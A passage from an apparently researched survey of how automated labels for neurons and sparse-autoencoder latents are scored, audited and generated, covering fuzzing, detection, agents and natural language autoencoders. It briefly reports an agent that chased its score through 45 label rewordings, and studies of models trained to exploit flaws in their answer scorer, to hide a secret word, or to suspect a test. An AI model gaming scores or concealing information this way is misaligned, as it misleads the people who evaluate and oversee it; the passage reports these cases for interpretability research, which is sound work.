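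These scores correlated at 0.78 with the human intruder scores and at 0.87 with the fuzzing scores. An ordinary embedding model did much worse, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.50, probably because it could not interpret the marks around the firing tokens. Paulo and Belrose therefore fine-tuned the model on about 300 latents from a different network, choosing only latents whose labels scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection. Some of the agreement with fuzzing may come from that choice, so the test is not fully independent of the label scores it is meant to replace.

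## What a high score leaves unproved

A label can score highly on one set of passages and still be wrong about much other text. OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL are useful for studying such errors because an outside team checked the best of them directly.

### An audit of high-scoring labels

Huang and colleagues drew 300 neurons at random from about 1,700 whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. (OpenAI's announcement had put the number at just over 1,000.) To test each label's precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that matched it and write a sentence around each one. To test recall, they searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text matched the label. They checked the test sentences by hand and found that more than 95% were valid.

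The average precision was 0.64, so the neurons failed to fire on over a third of the matching inputs, and the average recall was 0.50. The labels still contained some information, since their average F1 score was 0.56, while labels paired with random neurons scored zero. But the correlation between OpenAI's score and the F1 score was −0.1 among these 300 labels, so a label with a score of 0.95 was no more reliable than one with 0.82. All 300 had OpenAI scores between 0.8 and 1, so this result does not cover the rest of the scale.

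Labels about the form of a word, such as its spelling, did better than the rest, with a precision of 0.78 compared with 0.62. Huang and colleagues also read 100 of the labels that had missed some firings. In at least six cases the neuron fired on opposites: a neuron whose label was about the word "below" also fired on "above". Most of the unpredicted firings were on text unrelated to the label but with a theme of its own, as one would expect from polysemantic neurons.

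OpenAI's scores mainly reflect a neuron's strongest activations, whereas the audit counted any activation above zero. That difference could explain much of the low recall, but it cannot explain the low precision, because a threshold of zero makes it as easy as possible for an input that matches the label to count as a success.

Huang and colleagues explain how a label that is half false can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its label is "years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's test used ten passages, five with the neuron's top activations and five chosen at random. The top five all contain "2000", which the label predicts correctly. The mistake shows up only if a passage contains "2001". If a share *q* of the corpus does, the chance that at least one of the five random passages will is

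1 − (1 − q)⁵ ≈ 5q

If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the label gets a perfect score about 199 times out of 200. This estimate does not account for top passages that mention both years, and neighbouring years are more likely to appear together than most pairs of words. A test built from the label itself doesn't depend on chance in this way, because about half of its sentences would contain "2001".

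In their audit, Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect the model's behaviour as their labels suggest. They wrote tasks about common themes, such as numbers, verbs and locations. They swapped the activations of groups of neurons between prompts, as in the earlier example about years, and checked whether the output changed to match.

Changing groups of neurons chosen by their labels and scores changed the output about as often as changing random groups of the same size. Neurons with labels about numbers did better than random ones, but much worse than neurons chosen because their activations closely tracked the relevant tokens. Changing a single neuron did not change the output in any task tested.

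Puri and colleagues set one feature at a time in Gemma 2 2B to various strengths and measured how much more often the model's output contained the labelled concept. On their scale, 0 means no increase at any strength, and 1 means some strength produced the concept in every output. Neurons averaged about 0.01 and SAE latents about 0.17, although the same labels were fairly good at describing what activated the features.

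Neither result proves that the features have no related effect. Several neurons may carry the same information, in which case changing a few of them would make little difference, and Puri and colleagues' measure cannot detect a feature that suppresses a concept. But a high score does not show what effects a feature has, because the score did not measure them.

### Rare features

When a feature rarely fires, its label can have very low precision even with an excellent balanced accuracy. The earlier detection example showed the same problem, but its balanced accuracy was only 0.80. Suppose a feature fires in 1 of every 10,000 passages, and its label matches 90% of the passages that activate it and 1% of those that do not. The balanced accuracy is ½ × (0.90 + 0.99) = 0.945, but only about 0.9% of the passages that the label matches activate the feature.

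In a million passages, however, the feature fires in 100 and the label matches 90 of them. The label also matches 1% of the other 999,900, or 9,999 passages. Only 90 of the 10,089 matching passages activate the feature, so the precision is about 0.9%. In general,

precision = pt / [pt + (1 − p)f]

where *p* is the share of all passages that activate the feature, *t* is the share of activating passages that match the label, and *f* is the share of non-activating passages that match it. Balanced accuracy leaves out *p* altogether, so it is the same in every row of this table:

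| The feature fires in | Balanced accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 passage in 2 | 0.945 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.945 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.945 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.945 | 0.9% |

This problem is less severe for many latents, because they fire more often. If a latent fired on one token in 2,600 and its firings were well spread out, it would fire in roughly one 32-token passage in 80, and the same label would have a precision of about 53%.

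For the rarest feature in the table, raising precision to 50% would mean cutting *f* from 1% to about 0.009%. This roughly hundredfold reduction would raise balanced accuracy only from 0.945 to 0.950. A typical test could hardly distinguish the two labels, because with 50 random non-activating passages, the worse label would match none of them about 60% of the time.

How much the low precision matters depends on what someone uses the label for. The label fits 90% of the passages that activate the feature, so people can use it with some confidence to explain why the feature fired. But if they use it to predict that the feature will fire on a matching passage, they will be wrong 99 times out of 100. The label is still informative, because a matching passage is about 89 times as likely as an average one to activate the feature.

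Some of the false matches may also be scoring errors. A scorer that wrongly accepts 1% of ordinary passages would produce the same figures even if the label were perfect.

### Testing the metrics

Oikarinen and colleagues devised two simple checks to test which metrics can detect a label that is too narrow or too broad. Both start with a correct label and a list of the inputs that match it. The first check removes a random half of the matches, as if the label were too narrow. The second adds random inputs until the list is twice as long, as if the label were too broad. A good metric should score the altered label lower in both cases.

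They applied the checks to 18 metrics, using neurons and other features from several image and language models. The table gives the share of features for which the score fell by more than 0.001:

| Metric | Half the matches removed | Matches doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% |
| Precision | 46% | 100% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% |
| AUROC | 95% | 59% |
| Correlation, half top examples and half random inputs | 88% | 60% |
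| Correlation, ordinary sample of inputs | 99% | 100% |
| F1 score | 94% | 100% |

Only five metrics clearly passed, meaning that the score fell for more than 90% of features in every version of the checks. These were the F1 score, correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union (the number of inputs that both match the label and activate the feature, divided by the number that do at least one).

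Most of the failures occur because features fire rarely. A perfect label matches exactly the inputs on which its feature fires, a share *p* of the total. Broadening the label to match twice as many inputs lowers its balanced accuracy by p/[2(1 − p)]. That is 0.056 for a feature that fires on one input in ten, but only 0.00005 for one that fires on one in 10,000. The F1 score falls from 1 to 0.67 in both cases.

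The two correlation rows differ only in how the researchers chose the inputs. The mixture of inputs, which OpenAI also used, makes correlation behave more like recall. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is why Huang and colleagues found low F1 scores among labels with such high simulation scores.

Another test of the metrics used features whose meaning was already known, such as the final neurons of an image classifier, each of which stands for one category. Each metric scored every pairing of a neuron with a label, and the test measured how consistently the correct pairings ranked above the incorrect ones, with 1 as a perfect result. Correlation on an ordinary sample reached 0.88, balanced accuracy 0.80, and correlation on the mixture only 0.66. The lower result for the mixture may be partly due to sample size, since the mixture contained just 50 inputs.

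Real labels don't fail by matching random inputs, but Oikarinen and colleagues got almost the same results when they used genuine broader categories instead. They regard the checks as a minimum requirement, so a metric that passes them may still be unreliable in other ways.

Ordinary random sampling can be impractical for features that rarely fire. If a feature fires in one passage in 10,000, a random sample of 100 passages has about a 1% chance of containing one that activates it. Testers therefore have to collect activating passages separately, but they can correct for this by using the feature's true firing rate in the precision formula above. They also need enough random passages to estimate *f*, which can mean many thousands for a rare feature.

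New passages written from a label can reveal that it is too broad, but they cannot reveal that it is too narrow, because they leave out the activating inputs that the label misses.

### Test items that give away the answer

A metric can pass both checks and still be misleading if the test items contain clues to the right answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* looks for such clues with simple rules that use only facts about how the test was put together, such as how many tokens are marked, and ignore both the label and the words of each passage.

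The study's main data are 1,001 fuzzing runs from Neuronpedia, covering 500 random latents in an SAE for GPT-2 Small. In this version of fuzzing, the scorer should reject non-activating passages with marks on arbitrary tokens. Neuronpedia stored the scorers' answers but not the marks, so the study reconstructed the marks from the public code.

The code used different rules to decide how many tokens to mark in activating and non-activating passages. In an activating passage, it marked only tokens whose activation was at least 30% of the passage's maximum. In a non-activating passage, the number it marked was the average number of tokens with any activation in the activating passages, rounded up.

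For example, suppose three tokens in an activating passage have activations of 10, 2 and 1, and the rest have none. Only the first gets a mark. If this passage is typical, every non-activating passage gets three marks. Across the 1,001 runs, activating passages averaged 1.9 marks and non-activating ones averaged 3.6.

The count rule rejects a passage if it has exactly the number of marks that the code gives to non-activating passages, and accepts it otherwise. It beat the language models easily:

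| Method | Information used | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model scorers | The label and the marked passage | 0.838 |
| Count rule | The number of marks, and the number the code gives to non-activating passages | 0.969 |
| Largest-count rule | The number of marks in each passage of the run | 0.905 |
| Centre rule | Whether the ninth token has a mark | 0.979 |

The centre rule worked because the strongest activation was usually in the middle of each 17-token activating passage. The non-activating passages rarely had a mark there because the code reset its random number generator to the same seed each time and so kept choosing the same positions.

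The count rule has an unfair advantage because it uses the number of marks a non-activating passage gets, which the scorers aren't given. The largest-count rule doesn't need that number. It accepts passages with fewer marks than the highest count in the run. This rule came from looking at the data, which can make a rule seem better than it is, but in a second test, planned in advance, it scored 0.902 on 500 new latents, while the language models scored 0.844. On 27 runs from Gemma 2 2B, the difference was too uncertain to show whether the rule or the models did better.

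Other tests contain similar clues. The version of Delphi that the study examined always marks the 25th of 32 tokens in a non-activating passage, and a rule based on that position scores 0.978. OpenAI's published files list each neuron's five top passages first. Predicting an activation of 1 for every token in those five and 0 elsewhere gives an average correlation of 0.227 across 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 could not have used this clue, because it did not receive the passages in that order.

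A clue inflates a score only if the scorer uses it, and most of the evidence suggests that the language models did not count marks. The study removed the clue by giving the non-activating passages the same patterns of marks as the activating ones. The scores of the count and centre rules then fell to about 0.50, as expected. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original scorers, scored about 0.86 before and after the change.

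The evidence on position is less clear. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the other scorer, was 24 percentage points less likely to accept an activating passage when the middle token was unmarked. It may have been using the position, or those passages may have been harder to judge. For Llama, the difference was under 4 points and could easily be due to chance.

Scorers trained on such passages are a bigger worry, because they can learn the clues. In the study, a small model trained to predict activations without any labels achieved 83% of the score of an identical model trained with labels.

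*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* recommends publishing the score of the best label-free rule beside every label score. It proposes counting a score as evidence about a label only if the scorer beats that rule with the real label and fails to beat it with a label from another feature. The Neuronpedia scores do not meet the first condition. Llama's results on the corrected passages suggest that this standard can reject scores that depend little on the clues, so correcting the passages is better where possible.

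These findings are about whether a particular score, such as 0.84, is good. They do not show that published rankings of features or SAEs are wrong. For 49 latents, the study compared simulation scores on Neuronpedia's short windows with scores on longer passages cut at random positions. The average score fell from 0.48 to 0.33, mainly because the new passages were longer, but the two rankings of the latents had a correlation of 0.73.

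In a separate comparison, removing the mark clues barely changed a published difference of 0.03 between the fuzzing scores of two SAEs for Gemma 2 9B. The evidence that rankings are safe is still weak, because when the study added a position clue to half of a set of features, in all 200 trials its test for distorted rankings failed to detect the problem.

### Features from random networks

Even a label that is true of its feature may not be evidence of anything the subject model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the learned weights of Pythia language models, which had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers of similar size. They trained SAEs on these randomised models, labelled 100 latents from each SAE, and scored the labels with fuzzing.

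In the largest model, the scores for the random and trained networks were very similar. The gap was wider in the smallest models, which agrees with Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that scores distinguished a trained one-layer network from a random one.

Labels for latents in a random network can score well, probably because the network still processes text consistently. It converts each token into a fixed vector, and its random layers turn similar inputs into similar outputs, so a sparse autoencoder can find a direction that corresponds to a particular token. In one random network, for example, a latent's strongest activations were all on the word "papers". A label naming that word is accurate and easy to score, but the pattern comes from the text rather than from anything the network learned.

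Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which every occurrence of a token received a new random vector. Tokens then no longer had consistent vectors, and the scores fell almost to chance. Heap and colleagues do not settle how much of the structure comes from the text and how much the random layers add.

The random and trained networks did differ in how many kinds of token activated each latent. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy,

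H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where *pᵢ* is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token *i*, counted over its top examples. If all the activation is on one word, H is 0. If it is spread equally over eight words, H is ln 8, or about 2.08.

In the trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if the latents there represent more abstract ideas. In the random networks it stayed lower, and latents that responded to many different tokens generally had poor labels. Only the trained networks had latents with both high entropy and high label scores. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score cannot show that SAEs have found learned features, not that SAEs fail to find them.

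*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the SAE. For Gemma 2 2B, it compared an ordinary SAE with versions in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. GPT-4o mini labelled 200 latents from each SAE, then used each label to try to separate 50 activating passages from 50 random ones.

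An SAE whose decoder directions could turn only slightly from where they began came closest to matching the ordinary SAE. Its labels scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary SAE, with one training run of each.

The phrase "random directions" makes this result sound stronger than it is, because each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees from its starting point (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any given direction falling within that angle of one of the 73,728 starting points is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵. They conclude that the latents could not have lined up with the model's real features.

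But a direction can align substantially with a real feature without closely matching it. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can also have a cosine of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so even under the rule, training could align a vector with a feature far more than chance would.

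The encoder, which determines when a latent fires, was also trained. A label describes when a latent fires, so freezing the encoder is a more relevant test. The results there were much worse, with only about 30% of latents having labels that scored above 0.7. That is still a substantial share for latents whose encoder weights stayed at their random values, so a score of 0.7 on one latent is weak evidence that training shaped what the latent responds to.

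The constrained SAEs also came close to the ordinary one, but did not equal it, on two tests that don't involve labels. The first measured whether a single latent could identify a topic or sentiment, and the second whether changing latents could edit a fact in the model's output. Across different layers, models and SAE designs, the ordinary SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on the first test and 20 of 30 on the second.

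Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a case against using them. They recommend training the constrained versions alongside any new SAE and reporting the gap between them on each metric, over several training runs where possible.

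## Labels from experiments and labels read from the feature's direction

The labels tested so far came mostly from explainers that read a fixed list of examples and could not check their labels. Two newer approaches don't use a fixed list. In the first, an agent (a language model that can use tools) proposes labels, writes its own inputs to test them and measures how the feature responds. In the second, researchers train a model to take in an internal vector and describe it in words, without reading any examples.

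### One loop on an invented feature

Suppose a latent's top examples are "add two cups of flour", "three litres of stock" and "one pint of cream", and it fires on "cups", "litres" and "pint". An agent might proceed as follows:

1. Propose several labels that fit the examples, such as "quantities in recipes", "units of measurement" and "units of volume".
2. Write inputs on which these labels disagree.
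3. Run the inputs through the subject model and record the activations.
4. Discard the labels that made wrong predictions.
5. Look for a weakness in the surviving label, revise it and repeat.

The first round of tests might give these results, where "yes" means that the label predicts the latent will fire:

| Input | Quantities in recipes | Units of measurement | Units of volume | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
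| The tank holds forty litres of diesel | No | Yes | Yes | 8.1 |
| The plank is two metres long | No | Yes | No | 0 |
| Add three grams of yeast | Yes | Yes | No | 0 |

Only "units of volume" fits all three rows. Testing "Add two litres of stock" would not have helped to choose between the labels, because the latent should fire on it under all three.

The surviving label still has a weakness, since every unit that activated the latent followed a number. The agent tries "We measure diesel in litres" and gets an activation of 0, so the number matters. It then tries "Two cups stood on the shelf", where cups are objects, not units, and gets 7.4. "Two chairs stood on the shelf" gives 0. The cups and chairs sentences are a contrastive pair. They differ in one word, so the difference in activation must come from that word. The agent revises the label to "containers or units of volume after a number".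 An explainer that had read only the recipes would probably not have written it.

The loop misses any firings that the agent doesn't test for, such as those on Korean text, so it still needs activating examples from across a corpus.

### Agents that test their own labels

OpenAI used an early form of this loop in 2023, when it had GPT-4 revise its labels by suggesting counterexamples to them. MAIA, from 2024, is an agent that runs the loop on image models. According to *SAGE*, MAIA gives a vision-language model tools, including one for creating new images, and lets it design a series of experiments on a neuron.

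*SAGE* applies the idea to SAE latents in language models. GPT-5 reads a latent's ten top examples and proposes four labels. For each label, it writes a text that should activate the latent strongly, then measures the activation. It can accept, reject or refine the label, or keep it and try a different text. The final description combines the accepted labels.

The study compared these descriptions with labels that GPT-5 wrote in a single pass using Neuronpedia's method. It covered 120 latents, ten from each of four layers in three models. In the main test, a language model wrote new sentences from each description or label. A sentence counted as a success if the latent's peak activation on it was more than half the highest activation in the top examples. Averaged over the 12 layers, the success rate was 0.30 for the GPT-5 labels and 0.59 for the descriptions. The gain was smaller on a simulation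 test with held-out text, where the average correlation rose from 0.64 to 0.71.

The larger gain is on a test that is close to the loop's own rule for accepting labels. The test measures something like precision, so it favours narrow labels. For example, Neuronpedia's method labelled one latent as "terrestrial, land-based contexts", while *SAGE* described it as a detector for the word "terrestrial" and its fragments. A sentence containing the exact word is much more likely to succeed than one about land animals. The narrower label may well be correct, but a test of precision alone cannot show that.

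Some of the tests also confirmed the old label more than they corrected it. Neuronpedia's method had described another latent as responding to thread synchronisation in code, especially locks. *SAGE* found, as that label already implied, that the latent fired on locking code in several programming languages but not on "He turned the lock on the door."

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents an agent called InterpAgent, which tests each label on 12 inputs that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It then orders the labels by their average rank across seven metrics and revises them up to four times. In one successful case, a latent's first label was about "knowledge and understanding" in technology and troubleshooting, while the revised labels all described the text as informal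 French.

The main result is how often a revised label ranked above the original:

| Model that wrote and revised the labels | Features | A revised label came first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 79% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 83% |

These win rates do not show that a typical revised label is better than the original, because one original label was compared with as many as four revised ones. If all five were equally good, a revised label would come first 80% of the time. Gemini's result is almost exactly that, and Claude's 50 wins out of 60 are only two more than expected. With GPT-4o mini, the original label won about 37% of the time, nearly twice the expected 20%. Revision may still be worthwhile, since a user can keep the best of the five.

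One of the seven metrics, the paper's version of fuzzing, may also reward vague labels. It marks random tokens in activating examples and scores a label higher when the judge agrees that those tokens caused the activation, so a label broad enough to fit any token would score well.

The choice of contrasting inputs matters even without an agent. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) tests labels on near misses selected by similarity. The paper reports that these tests exposed biases in existing methods, whose labels tended to be too broad. Its own method structures each label into separate components and revises it along several branches of a tree. The paper found that both changes improved the labels.

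Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) apply similar tests to features that supposedly detect reasoning. These features may respond only to cues that often accompany reasoning, such as particular words. To check this, the researchers inject tokens into text and use a language model to help construct counterexamples.

### An agent that did not beat the standard pipeline

In June 2026, Parkhamchuk and Payne reported a less encouraging result. They had first read the labels that Delphi, EleutherAI's library, produced for 50 latents in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, and judged 19 inadequate. Seven fit the range of inputs that activate the latent poorly, seven left out the latent's effect on the output, which would have described it better, two were false, and three were hard to read.

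They then built an agent to fix these problems. It could write positive and negative tests, generate contrastive pairs, sample weak activations and steer the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the labels for both the agent and Delphi, and also scored them. Human interpretability researchers wrote a third set using Neuronpedia's tools. These are the average scores for 27 latents:

| Labels from | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding similarity | Average |
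|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The report's summary compares 58% for the experts with 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi, but the 58% is for detection alone. The experts averaged 67.6% over all three tests. The gap between the agent and Delphi is small for a sample of 27 latents, and each had the best score on 13 of them.

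This result conflicts with *SAGE* less than it appears to. Detection and fuzzing use passages from a corpus, so the closest comparison is *SAGE*'s simulation test, where the gain was also small. The baseline here was also probably harder to beat, because Delphi normally shows the explainer 40 examples from the whole activation range, whereas *SAGE*'s baseline labels were based on ten top examples. *SAGE* also used GPT-5, a more capable model than Haiku 4.5, and drew its latents from 12 layers instead of one.

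The scores also depend on the mix of latents. The best of the three labels averaged 91.6% for latents with at least half of their total activation on a single token, and 76.7% for latents with less than a tenth on any one token.

Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the scores may have a ceiling because no short label can describe some latents well. They treat the experts' low scores as weak evidence for this, but those scores could equally reflect a scorer that handles careful labels badly. For one latent, Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The experts' label covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. A scorer that applied the longer label correctly would still accept every passage containing "so far". The longer label should score much lower only if the other two phrases were common in the non-activating passages, which seems unlikely.

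They also found that a simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both the agent and Delphi. Some of that gain may be luck, but the result suggests that neither had reached the highest achievable score.

The agent also learned to pursue the score. On one latent, it tested four theories, then tried 45 rewordings of its label to gain about 2%, without running another experiment. It rarely used its steering tool, because the scores did not reward labels about effects. The agent found better labels for some latents where Delphi had failed. For example, Delphi had linked one latent to the word "on", while the agent correctly linked it to nouns related to television.

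These investigations cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per latent, thousands of times Paulo and colleagues' estimate of $0.0002 for writing one label. Investigating every latent in an SAE with 34 million latents would cost between $13 million and $58 million. Agents are therefore better suited to checking a few important labels than to labelling a whole SAE.

### Putting a decoder direction into words

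*SAEVerbalizer* needs no activating examples once training is complete. It adds a latent's decoder direction to the vectors inside a language model while the model reads a fixed request for an explanation:

h′ = h + α n̄ v̂

Here *h* is the vector at one token of the request, v̂ is the decoder direction scaled to length 1, n̄ is the average length of the vectors at the tokens receiving the injection, and α is usually 0.2. With α = 0.2 and an average length of 50, the method adds a vector of length 10 in the latent's direction. The model's later layers then process the altered vectors to generate a label.

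The training signal comes from existing labels. A language model filtered Neuronpedia's labels for latents whose examples shared a coherent pattern and whose labels were specific and well supported. The researchers trained the later layers to produce the matching label for each direction, using up to 48,000 pairs. They then tested the model on new latents, with a judge deciding whether its label agreed with Neuronpedia's. These are the rates of agreement for the best configuration, which used Gemma 3 27B:

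| Test latents | No training | 1,500 pairs | 48,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 that met the training standard | 1.6% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| 1,000 that met a stricter standard | 1.2% | 41.3% | 56.1% |
| 200 low-numbered ones that met the stricter standard | 2.5% | 74.0% | 80.5% |

This type of SAE prioritises low-numbered latents during its own training, so 80.5% is not typical. Smaller models did worse, and directions from later layers were harder to describe. The trained model could also label latents from a different SAE for the same layer, and its labels agreed with Neuronpedia's for 64.4% of the latents that met the training standard. When the researchers injected directions for "love and enthusiasm" and "coffee and its contexts" together, the model wrote "love of coffee".

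A label can agree with Neuronpedia's and still be wrong, as *SAEVerbalizer* acknowledges. Neuronpedia's labels come from top examples, so a model that learns to imitate them may also learn their mistakes. A label that differs from Neuronpedia's may be better. Neuronpedia describes one latent as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", but its strongest activations are always on the word "forever", which is the label the new model gave it.

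The method also uses only the decoder direction, not the encoder that determines when the latent fires. The two are usually related, but the decoder direction doesn't specify a threshold or guarantee that the latent fires on every matching input. Finding the label's precision and recall still requires measuring activations.

### Natural language autoencoders

*SAEVerbalizer* depends on labels that somebody has already written. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained models at Anthropic to describe activations with a different signal. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, has two parts. The verbalizer turns a vector into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into a vector. Both start as copies of the subject model, although the reconstructor keeps only the earlier layers.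 Training works like this:

1. Take the residual-stream vector *h* at one token in one layer.
2. Insert it into the verbalizer's prompt in place of a token, and have the verbalizer write an explanation of under 500 tokens.
3. Give only this text to the reconstructor, which produces an estimate ĥ.
4. Train the reconstructor to reduce the squared distance between *h* and ĥ, and use reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for text that makes the distance small.

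No one knows what an activation really encodes, so no one can directly check whether an explanation is accurate. As Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains, accurate reconstruction serves as a substitute. The usual measure is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. A first stage, in which the models learned from text summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

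Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the explanations also became more informative, using cases where they could predict what an activation should contain. Scores on five such tests rose during training, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test with Claude Opus 4.6, for example, accuracy went from 83% to 86%.

They also ran interventions. Opus 4.6 tends to complete the couplet "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's explanation of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the explanation, along with related words, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations made it rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This suggests the explanation had identified something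 the model uses. However, replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction did not change the rhyme.

NLAs describe whole activations, but Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, also tried using one to explain SAE latents. They passed the latents' decoder directions to a verbalizer that Anthropic had trained on ordinary activations of Gemma 3 27B, and it wrote "passable" explanations for some latents. Lin and Chanin call the experiment unscientific and do not know why it sometimes works.

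They also tried scoring existing labels by using the reconstructor to turn each label into a vector, then comparing that vector with the latent's direction. The scores were almost always very poor. One likely reason is that the reconstructor produces a whole activation, which combines many directions. If an activation were the sum of 50 equally strong directions at right angles to one another, even a perfect reconstruction of it would have a cosine similarity of only 1/√50, or about 0.14, with any one of them.

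In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tried another unfamiliar kind of input. They took models that had learned to conceal a secret word and subtracted the original models' activations from theirs. The verbalizer's descriptions of the differences revealed the word for most of these models. Verbalizers can evidently handle some vectors unlike those in their training, but neither study shows that verbalizers label SAE latents reliably in general.

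### Invented details

NLA explanations often contain false statements. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims from explanations and compare them with the input text. They found several patterns:

- The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved.
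- Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about names, quotations and other specifics.
- Claims that recurred at several of the last ten tokens were more likely to be true.
- Deleting true claims damaged reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were false.

All of this concerns claims about the input, which anyone can check by reading the input. The main reason to use an NLA is to learn what the model is planning or suspects, and the error rate for claims of that kind is unknown.

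Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the problem lies in the training signal. Reconstruction requires a text that identifies the activation, and a false text can do that. If the verbalizer wrote "Lyon" whenever an activation was about Marseille, and the reconstructor learned to turn "Lyon" back into the Marseille activation, reconstruction could be perfect even though every explanation was wrong.

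Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. These changes reduced the FVE only slightly, which is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording. They would not reveal the Lyon code, because the city's name is the same in French. The deletion test gives the objection some further support, because removing false claims related to the input hurt reconstruction more than removing unrelated ones. A claim that names the wrong chronicle but the right dynasty may help the reconstructor, so training may do little to eliminate it.

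An explanation can have a high FVE as a whole and still contain a false sentence that a reader cares about. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges each claim separately, checking whether it is true of the activation and grounded in it.

A further objection is that a verbalizer might reconstruct the nearby text and draw conclusions from it, instead of reporting what the activation contains. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested verbalizers on 12 models that had learned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The explanations named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. The verbalizers could not have copied the word from the text, since it never appeared there, but they might have guessed it from the hints.

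### Why one reading needs independent checks

Those percentages also mean that a single reading can rule out little. At any one position, an explanation had at least a 73% chance of not naming the word. If the positions were independent, ten readings would reveal it at least once between 78% and 96% of the time. But neighbouring activations share most of their context, so ten adjacent readings would reveal it less often.

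The sentences of a long, fluent explanation are not separate pieces of evidence, because they all describe one vector, at one token, in one layer. Sampling another explanation of the same vector shows how consistent the verbalizer is but adds no new observation of the subject model. An explanation also doesn't establish what a feature does in general, because an ordinary activation combines many features, and an explanation of a single decoder direction doesn't show when the latent fires.

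The choice of token and layer can change the conclusion. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but the explanations did not mention this suspicion, even at tokens next to these statements. In another experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. Explanations from an NLA for a layer just before the middle of the model described those flaws as a known phenomenon. Explanations from NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned some of the model's specific habits but not that the flaws were a known phenomenon.

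Independent checks need information that the verbalizer did not supply. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses known facts, such as the native language of people who wrote essays in English. The model may represent that language even if it would refuse to state it, and the researchers can compare the explanation with the language recorded for the writer.

When the answer is not known in advance, other kinds of evidence can test the reading. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case, the NLA's explanations referred to Russian well before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. They examined four more conversations, each with a different language, and found that the explanations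 repeatedly mentioned the language of the coming reply and almost never any other foreign language. They therefore suspected that someone had translated some of the training prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found matching examples.

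## Features with several meanings or with effects their triggers do not show

Almost every method covered so far gives a feature a single description, usually of what makes it fire. One description works badly for a feature that fires on several unrelated things, and a description of the triggers can mislead people who want to know how the feature changes the model's output. Much of the recent work on both problems is about neurons.

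### Neurons against SAE latents

Paulo and colleagues put both kinds of feature through the same pipeline, with Llama 3.1 70B as explainer and scorer. To make the neurons sparser, they counted a neuron only when it was among the 32 or the 256 most active on a token. These are the median scores:

| Features | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 131,000 latents | 0.76 | 0.74 |
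| Gemma 2 9B, SAE with 16,000 latents | 0.73 | 0.70 |
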